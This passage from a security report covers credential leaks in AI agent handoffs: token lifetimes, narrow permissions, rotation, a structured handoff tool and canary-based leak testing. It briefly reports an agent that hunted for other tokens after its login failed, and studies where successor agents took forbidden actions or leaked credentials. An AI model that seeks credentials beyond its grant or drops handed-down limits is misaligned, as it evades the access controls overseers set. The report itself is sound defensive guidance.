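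The design also leaves a gap for accidental exposure, because a mandate limits which actions the agent can take but not the content of those actions. If the developer has authorised the agent to comment on the ticket, the authenticator will sign a comment that contains the database password. The design protects the agent's own credentials, but not a password that entered the context by another route.

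### Why many tools still need static keys

*Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers from Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025). Of those servers, 88% needed a credential, 53% depended on static credentials (API keys or personal access tokens), and 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer works for Astrix, a company that sells short-lived credentials for agents.

The study's figures are less precise than they look. Skverer downloaded the README file, a project's introductory page, from 5,205 repositories and had a language model classify what each one mentioned. He didn't examine the servers' code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers. The model also labeled 26.4% "unknown" because they mentioned credentials without a clear type. Skverer warns that the 88% figure is probably inaccurate,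 since the model may have counted some servers that don't need a credential.

The main conclusion holds despite these problems. The static, OAuth and unknown groups add up to 88%, so they seem not to overlap. Even if every unknown server used OAuth, OAuth's share would be about 35%, still well below the 53% with static keys. However, the study dates from October 2025, and there seems to be no later count showing whether OAuth has become more common.

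A server's author can't always fix this. *Overlaying Governance* states that MCP requires OAuth 2.1, but a server that accepts OAuth from the agent still has to log in to the service behind it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many of those services don't support OAuth, so the server needs a long-term API key. Astrix released a tool that fetches such keys from a vault when the server starts. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't narrow a key's permissions or shorten its lifetime, although it lets a company rotate the key automatically.

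For a service like this, the practical choice is to give each agent its own key, with the narrowest permissions the service offers, and store the key in a broker or tool server. The company can then at least revoke one agent's key without disrupting anyone else.

### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a token works for a time $L$ after the server issues it, and leaks at a moment $T$ that is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. Someone finds it after a delay $d$. The token still works if $T + d < L$, in other words if it leaked during the first $L - d$ of its life. The chance of this is

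$$P(\text{still works}) = \frac{L-d}{L} = 1 - \frac{d}{L} \quad \text{for } d < L,$$

and zero for longer delays. With a delay of ten minutes, a 60-minute token still works in 83% of cases and a 15-minute token in 33%.

| Delay before someone finds it | 15-minute token | 60-minute token | 8-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 minutes | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 50% | 94% |
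| 2 hours | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A key without an expiry date would have 100% in every row until somebody revoked it.

The finder also has less time to use a short-lived token. Averaged over all leaks, including those where the token has already expired, the usable time left is $(L-d)^2/2L$. With a ten-minute delay, this is almost 21 minutes for the 60-minute token and 50 seconds for the 15-minute one. Cutting the lifetime to a quarter cuts the average usable time by a factor of 25, but a program that is waiting for tokens can easily use one within 50 seconds.

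The delay depends mostly on the audience. If contractors open the ticket the next morning, any of these tokens will have expired. On public GitHub, the delay can be much shorter. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) makes this argument in its title. GitGuardian, which sells products for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article, but the concern is reasonable because a program can watch new commits all day. Expiry does little to stop a program that reads a token at once, though it works well against a person who comes across an old note.

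Tokens sometimes tend to leak early in their lifetime. When a login fails, the program often prints the token on its first use, when nearly its whole lifetime remains. A 15-minute token that leaks this way will almost certainly still work ten minutes later. Assuming that it was equally likely to leak at any moment would put that chance at only one in three.

Short lifetimes also have a drawback: when a task outlasts its token, some component must hold a longer-lived root credential that can request new ones. A three-hour migration with 15-minute tokens, for example, needs a new token every quarter of an hour. If the root credential is a refresh token in the agent's environment, the agent can leak it as easily as a password, and the short lifetime of the other tokens gives little protection. *Agent Authenticator* keeps the root key in hardware. *Delegation Without Trust* mentions SPIFFE, a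 standard under which the platform that runs a program gives it an identity and replaces the credential automatically. Both approaches still need a root credential, but they keep it away from the agent.

### Where a narrower scope would have prevented publication

Narrow permissions usually limit the damage after a leak, but they can also prevent some leaks. The agents in *PixelLeak* published screenshots by creating public repositories in developers' personal accounts. If the company had given its agent an identity that could push to a branch of one repository, open a pull request there and attach pictures, but couldn't create repositories, the upload would have failed regardless of the agent's reasoning.

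This works only if the agent can't reach the developer's own login. If she is still logged in to `gh` on the same machine, the agent may switch to her account after the refusal. At Anthropic, an agent whose login failed started searching for other tokens. The agent therefore has to run where her login isn't available, for example in a container.

Some permissions to leave out are easy to overlook:

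| Task | The agent needs to | The agent doesn't need to |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a page and show the result | Push to a branch, open a pull request and attach pictures | Create repositories or gists, or make a repository public |
| Run the migration | Change tables in one database | Reach other databases or create database users |
| Post the handoff note | Comment on one ticket | Invite people to the ticket |

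Permission to create credentials needs particular care because a new credential can outlast the one used to create it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* considers what should happen when a permitted action returns something that carries its own permissions. An agent with a 15-minute token might be allowed to create an API key that never expires, which would defeat the token's time limit. Few tasks require an agent to create keys, so it rarely needs this permission.

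Narrow permissions can also be unsafe in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email, and therefore email a confidential document to an outsider. Similarly, the migration agent is allowed to read the migration log and comment on the ticket, so it could post the password from the log on the ticket. No setting for either permission would prevent this, so the note itself still needs checking.

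Somebody also has to decide which permissions each task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that automatically chooses the permissions whose meaning best matches the task. This could save a lot of work, but "show the reviewer the new page" might match a permission to publish, which would repeat the agents' original mistake. Developers should exclude permissions such as making a repository public from any automatic selection.

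### Rotate first, then clean up

After a leak, replacing the credential comes before deleting copies, because nobody can tell how many copies exist. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian counted passwords and keys from Claude Code settings files and also found 613 secrets in public Docker images, and one token for Cloudflare, a web services company, was in 559 versions of the same image. Deleting the file from the project would leave all those versions in place.

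Other copies are just as persistent:

- **Old versions of a file.** Deleting a file leaves its secrets in the repository's history, where Apiiro found hundreds, according to GitLab.
- **Forks.** Researchers at the security company Wiz found tokens in a deleted fork that gave access to about a thousand private AI models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*.
- **Published packages.** Lakera's study of npm led to the advice that developers replace exposed credentials promptly, since they can't remove them from a package afterwards, according to the Japanese technology site @IT.

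Many owners never replace a leaked credential. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials that people uploaded between January 2025 and early November 2026, and 5,343 of them, about 17%, worked when it detected them. The others may have been expired, revoked or fake, or GitGuardian may have been unable to check them. *The Persistence Problem* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports earlier GitGuardian data in which some credentials that had been public since 2022 still worked. It attributes this partly to owners who don't know about the leak and partly to the work of replacing credentials, since several services may use the same password and all have to change at the same time.

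Dealing with an exposed credential takes much less work if the agent has its own. If a migration note exposes a database password that ten programs share, the developer has to update all ten, which may cause an outage. If the note exposes a login that only the agent uses, she can disable it at once, and only the agent stops working.

A sensible order after a leak is:

1. **Disable the credential.** If it is public and powerful, revoke it immediately, even if something breaks. If only a few colleagues could see it, there is usually time to give the programs a new one first.
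2. **End whatever it started.** Close open sessions and revoke any refresh tokens or keys that someone could have created with it.
3. **Check its use.** Look through the service's records from the moment of the leak. If the agent has its own identity, anything outside its task is easier to notice.
4. **Remove the copies.** Start with the handoff, then clean the transcript, memory files and repository history. Ask the owners of known forks to do the same.
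5. **Fix the cause.** Otherwise the tool that printed or saved the old password will do the same with the new one.

A token that expired before anyone noticed the leak needs no replacement, but the developer should still check how it was used while it was valid. If the token is still valid, revoking it may not take effect immediately. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry date, without contacting the authorization server, so they accept it until it expires. This delay hardly matters with a 15-minute token, but with an eight-hour token the developer may have to block the agent's account at the service itself.

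Outsiders often discover a leak before the owner does, so they need a way to report it. Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found verified secrets from 65% of them on GitHub. It tried to notify every affected company, but in half of the cases its message didn't get through or nobody replied. If a company published an address for security reports and had someone read them every day, it could start rotating leaked credentials sooner.

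## Building a handoff and testing it for leaks

After replacing the leaked database password, the developer needs a way to keep passwords out of the next migration note. An agent that writes its own note works from its context, which still contains the failed login and the connection string. A tool can instead build the note from a few fields, so that nothing from the transcript is included by default.

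### Assembling the note

Suppose a company gives its agents a tool called `create_handoff` and no other way to post a note. It could work like this:

1. The agent names the person who will take over and the place where the note should go. The tool looks up everyone who can read that place.
2. The tool fills in what it can from its own records, such as which migration files ran. The agent writes the remaining fields, including the current state and the next step.
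3. For access, the agent gives a secret reference or asks for the recipient to get her own token. The tool rejects anything else in this field.
4. The agent lists each file to attach. The tool doesn't accept whole folders or the session log.
5. The tool scans the finished note and its attachments for the credentials it knows about and for common formats.
6. The tool posts the note only if everyone who can read the destination can already read the sources.

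If a note draws on several sources, its readers have to be entitled to all of them. With $R$ for the set of people who can read something, the rule for a note based on the repository and the migration log is:

$$R_{\text{note}} \subseteq R_{\text{repository}} \cap R_{\text{log}}$$

The contractors can read ticket 482 but neither of the sources, so the tool would refuse to post the note there.

The wording of the fields matters too. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) compares OpenClaw with SeClaw, a version with extra defences that sends notifications through a tool with a fixed `body` field. The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been redacting credentials in free prose, then put the real values into required fields. A field called "database password" would invite the same mistake. A field that accepts only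 text in the form of a secret reference gives the agent something safe to enter.

### The migration note, unsafe and safe

In this version of the example, the agent has added a `region` column to the table of customers. Its first login failed because of a wrong encryption setting. A colleague, Dana, now has to fill in the column for existing customers after 20:00, when the database is quiet. Left to itself, the agent might post this on the ticket:

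```
Migration done. The first attempt failed:

  could not connect to
  postgres://admin:dummy-pass-123@db1/prod?sslmode=disable

I changed sslmode to "require" and it worked. Still to do:
run backfill_region.sql tonight. You can use the same login.
Full log attached: session.log
```

The password is in the error message and again in the attached log. Dana needs neither copy. She does need several things that the note leaves out, such as how to tell whether her step worked. With `create_handoff`, she would get this:

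```
To:         Dana, database team
Posted to:  database team board (6 readers)
Done:       add_column.sql ran on db1/prod at 14:10, 3 changes applied
State:      customers.region exists but is empty for existing customers
Problem:    first login failed because sslmode was "disable", now "require"
Next step:  ./run-migration backfill_region.sql
Limits:     do not run the next step before 20:00
Check:      ./run-migration count_missing.sql should return 0
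Undo:       ./run-migration drop_column.sql
Access:     store://prod/db1/migration (open with your own login)
Files:      backfill_region.sql, count_missing.sql, drop_column.sql
Log:        run 7f3a, database administrators only
```

The `run-migration` script signs in to the company's secret store as Dana, fetches the password and connects to the database, so she can do the remaining work, check it and undo it without seeing the password. The note includes the useful part of the failed login, the name of the wrong setting. If something unexpected happens, she can open the full log in its original location, which the tool has not copied elsewhere.

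The contractors may still want to know how the migration is going. The developer can approve a standard line for the ticket in advance, such as "The database team is working on this", so the update contains nothing the agent wrote.

### When the recipient needs a new credential

The safe note assumes that Dana can already open the entry in the store. If she can't, the agent may be tempted to help by pasting the password. The tool should offer an access request instead:

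```
For:       Dana
Needs:     update customers.region on db1/prod
Period:    20:00 to 23:00 today
Reason:    backfill for ticket 482
Approver:  owner of db1
```

The owner approves the request, and the system issues a login directly to Dana. The note says only that she should expect one. The tool should send the request as soon as the agent knows who will take over, because the owner may have gone home by 20:00. If nobody approves it in time, the developer can run the step herself or postpone it, since the application works with an empty column.

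The agent shouldn't be able to grant the access itself. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design doesn't let agents read stored secrets or issue tokens, because either permission would give them a direct way to gain more privileges. If the recipient is another agent, the first agent can delegate part of its authority without sending a token.

Some systems have only one shared password, so the owner can't issue Dana a separate login. The owner can instead give her access to the entry in the store for the evening and rotate the password the next day. This is worse than a login of her own, because nobody can tell her actions in the database from anyone else's, but it still keeps the password out of the note.

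If a recipient outside the company can't use its credential store, a person, not the agent, should deliver the credential through a separate private channel. The credential should have the narrowest scope and shortest lifetime that the work allows. A common way to send it is a link that works only once. Until someone opens the link, anyone who has it can get the credential, so the link should stay out of the handoff too.

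### What recipients lose with each format

The obvious alternatives to fixed fields are to send the whole transcript or to let the agent write a summary.

| Format | What the recipient loses | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Time spent finding the relevant parts | Anything that any tool printed |
| Free-text summary | Whatever the agent left out or weakened | Anything the agent chose to copy |
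| Structured fields | Details that no field asks for | Values in the fields the agent writes, and in listed files |

Two experiments measured the losses. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks. A second agent took over with either the repository alone or the repository plus a transcript, a summary or structured notes. Three models were tested as successors, for a total of 2,172 takeovers. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used 739 synthetic tasks in which the successor had to respect earlier decisions and take account of finished work. The table shows one successor from each experiment. A step is one action or one result.

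| What the successor received | GPT-5.4 met every requirement | Qwen solved the programming task | Qwen's median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | – | 46.4% | 99 |
| Full transcript | 57.9% | 52.5% | 41 |
| Only the end of the transcript | 44.7% | – | – |
| Free-text summary | 42.8% | 51.4% | 53 |
| Structured fields | 52.1% | 50.8% | 55 |

The full transcript gave the best results in both experiments. Structured fields clearly beat a summary in the synthetic tasks, but the comparison wasn't quite even because the tool had cut some summaries short and the structured version of one type of task had been prepared with extra information. On the 429 tasks without these problems, structured fields still scored about three points higher on average.

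In the programming tasks, summaries and structured notes did about equally well. Qwen's gains over working from the repository alone were small enough to be chance, but it took far fewer steps, and that difference held up when the researchers repeated some of the takeovers. So if a company moves from transcripts to structured notes, its agents will probably do somewhat more work after each handoff and may finish slightly fewer tasks.

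Neither experiment counted leaks, but the length of the handoffs gives some idea of the difference. In KC and Budathoki's test, the successor's first prompt was typically 87,000 characters long with a transcript and 10,000 with structured notes. The task itself took up about 7,200 characters in each prompt. The transcript therefore added roughly 80,000 characters that could contain a password, while the notes added fewer than 3,000, which a person can read before sending them.

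*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on chains of handoffs and found that all of them lost knowledge. Most of the loss came from summarising an earlier summary, so a tool like `create_handoff` should fill in its fields from the original records each time, not from the previous note.

Restrictions can also weaken during a handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied handoffs in which the next agent had to obey a fixed restriction. In one set of 120 runs with summaries, the restriction survived in 65.8%, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 30.8%. The agent never took that action in the matched control runs. The safe note therefore has a separate field for limits, which the tool should copy word for word. An instruction such as "do not post the log on the ticket" belongs in that field.

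An agent can still make mistakes when it works from a correct note. Li, Maeda and colleagues looked at 114 continuations from structured notes that recorded a finished update, and in two of them the successor repeated the update. The `run-migration` script should block any attempt to apply the same file twice, regardless of the note.

### Experiments on leaks between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is the largest experiment on messages between agents, and it concerns personal and business data. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran them with five models from 2024. One agent coordinated the task and delegated work to another. A typical scenario contained 29 private facts, of which the task needed three. The researchers counted a leak when any of the other facts appeared where it wasn't needed.

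About half of the runs (2,485) involved no attack. Private facts leaked into the final output in 26.6% of these runs, into messages between the agents in 69.3%, and into shared memory in 46.4%. Checking only the final output would have missed most of the runs with a leak.

The 69.3% figure for messages is uncertain, however. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes the difference to attacks in the larger experiment, but that can't be right, because the 69.3% comes from runs without attacks. The rate seems to depend heavily on which tasks are sampled.

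These rates don't carry over to credentials. In the paper's breakdown by type, 82% of the leaks were paraphrases, such as a mention of diabetes in place of a diagnostic code, and a paraphrased password is useless. An agent may also be more careful with a password than with a customer's address, or it may copy the password because the next agent needs it to log in.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested a filter that masks unneeded facts in messages and memory. Over 120 scenarios, a third of them without attacks, it cut leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the masked facts. Masking credentials should cause fewer failures, since a reference to the secret can replace its value.

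Niu and colleagues planted canary credentials in an agent's working folder and searched nine kinds of output for them, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs. In 146 tasks about data leaving the agent, the leak rate ranged from 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one platform to 67.8% for GPT-5.4 on another.

Many of these tasks involve ordinary work, although the researchers call them all adversarial. In one type, the user asks the agent to summarise a project's configuration in a document and email the link to colleagues. In another, the agent reads a password while debugging a login and later copies it into an unrelated guide for new staff. In a third, one agent leaves credentials in a shared folder and another reads them. Going by the descriptions, about 80 of the 146 tasks need no attacker. The overall rates combine these with tasks that include a planted request for the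 credentials.

The paper separately scores one type of ordinary request, in which the user asks the agent to read its own log and report recent tool calls. On SeClaw, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, where 1 means no credential leaked. This suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, although there were only ten such tasks. The scoring is also stricter than this report's definition of exposure, because a reply containing a credential counts as a leak even if the user owns that credential.

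*Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched the posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings from 101 agents that looked like API keys. A match shows only that a string has the right format, so some of them may have been examples or fakes.

Jha and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that benchmarks for leaks under realistic development conditions are lacking. None of these experiments gives an overall rate at which agents accidentally pass on credentials during ordinary work. A company that wants this figure has to measure it on its own tasks.

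### Testing with canary credentials

A company can do this by planting canary credentials where agents normally come across real ones, then searching everything the agents hand over. Each canary should be different, so that a leak also reveals its route:

| Where to plant the canary | What a leak would suggest |
|---|---|
| A password in `.env` | The agent copied the file or committed it |
| A token in an environment variable | A program printed its environment |
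| A connection string in a database error | The agent pasted a failed login into its note |
| A key in a memory file | An earlier session's notes reached a new handoff |

The canaries must not work anywhere, but they should look real. A value such as `dummy-pass-123` is a poor choice because a model may recognise it as fake and share it when it would withhold a real password. Some canaries should have a provider's format and others should look like passwords people make up, since scanners treat the two differently.

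The test then has four steps:

1. Give the agent ordinary tasks, such as a migration, a bug fix or a page change with screenshots. Don't mention secrets or the test. Start each run in a fresh environment, so that one run can't affect the next.
2. Collect every handoff, including old commits, descriptions of pull requests, messages to other agents, memory files and packages. Jha and colleagues point out that agents can leak through temporary output that nobody stores, so the test has to record messages as the agent sends them.
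3. Search for each canary as plain text and in encoded forms. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), which tests whether models reveal secrets learned in training, removes everything except letters and digits before it searches, so spaces or hyphens can't hide a match. It also decodes possible base64 once and searches the result. Screenshots need text recognition or a person to look at them.
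4. Record whether the agent finished the task.

The last step matters because, under Niu and colleagues' scoring for leaks, an agent that did nothing would get full marks. *V³AST-Bench* avoids this by sorting runs into three outcomes: "safe" if the agent finished the task without sending a canary, "compromised" if it sent one, and "incomplete" if it did neither. A company should also record whether the agent finished the task in compromised runs, since that shows how much useful work a stricter defence might interrupt.

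Before relying on a clean result, the testers should put a canary into a note and check that the search finds it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether nothing leaked or the search failed.

Even a working test with no leaks leaves some uncertainty. If each run leaks with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

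$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 300 runs without a leak, the upper bound is about 1%, so a company that sends 1,000 handoffs a month could still have up to about ten leaks a month. After only 30 clean runs, the bound is about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs does leak, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

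The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the company's real work. A company that runs the migration 300 times learns a lot about that migration but little about screenshots. Many different tasks with a few runs each make a better test. The result applies only to the models and tools tested, so a company should repeat the test after a major update to either.

### Combining two defences

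Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 handoffs would contain a secret if nobody did anything about it. The figure is only an illustration. A scanner that finds 80.8% of them, the share of Apiiro's files that at least one of two scanners flagged, would leave about ten:

$$50 \times (1 - 0.808) = 9.6$$

Now suppose the company also withholds credentials from its agents, and this prevents 90% of the cases before the scanner runs. Only five handoffs with a secret reach the scanner, and about one gets through:

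$$50 \times (1 - 0.9) \times (1 - 0.808) = 0.96$$

This second result is probably too optimistic. It depends on the scanner finding the same share of the remaining secrets as of the original ones, but withholding credentials changes which kinds of secrets remain. Credential brokers mostly cover keys for web services, many of which have a format that scanners recognise. The remaining secrets are more likely to be database passwords and logins typed into commands, which scanners often miss.

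| Share of the remaining five that the scanner finds | Secrets that get through |
|---|---|
| 80.8% | About 1 |
| 50% | 2 or 3 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 0% | 5 |

In the worst case, the scanner adds nothing, because all five remaining secrets are among the ten or so that it would have missed. But if the company withholds the passwords that scanners miss, the scanner may catch all five that remain. A company should therefore start with the database passwords, for example by putting them behind a tool server, even though a broker for web keys may be easier to set up.

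The scanner can search for the exact values of any passwords that the agent must still be able to access. The company can then repeat the canary test with both defences on, using many canaries that look like ordinary words. This measures the combined leak rate without assuming that the two defences fail independently.
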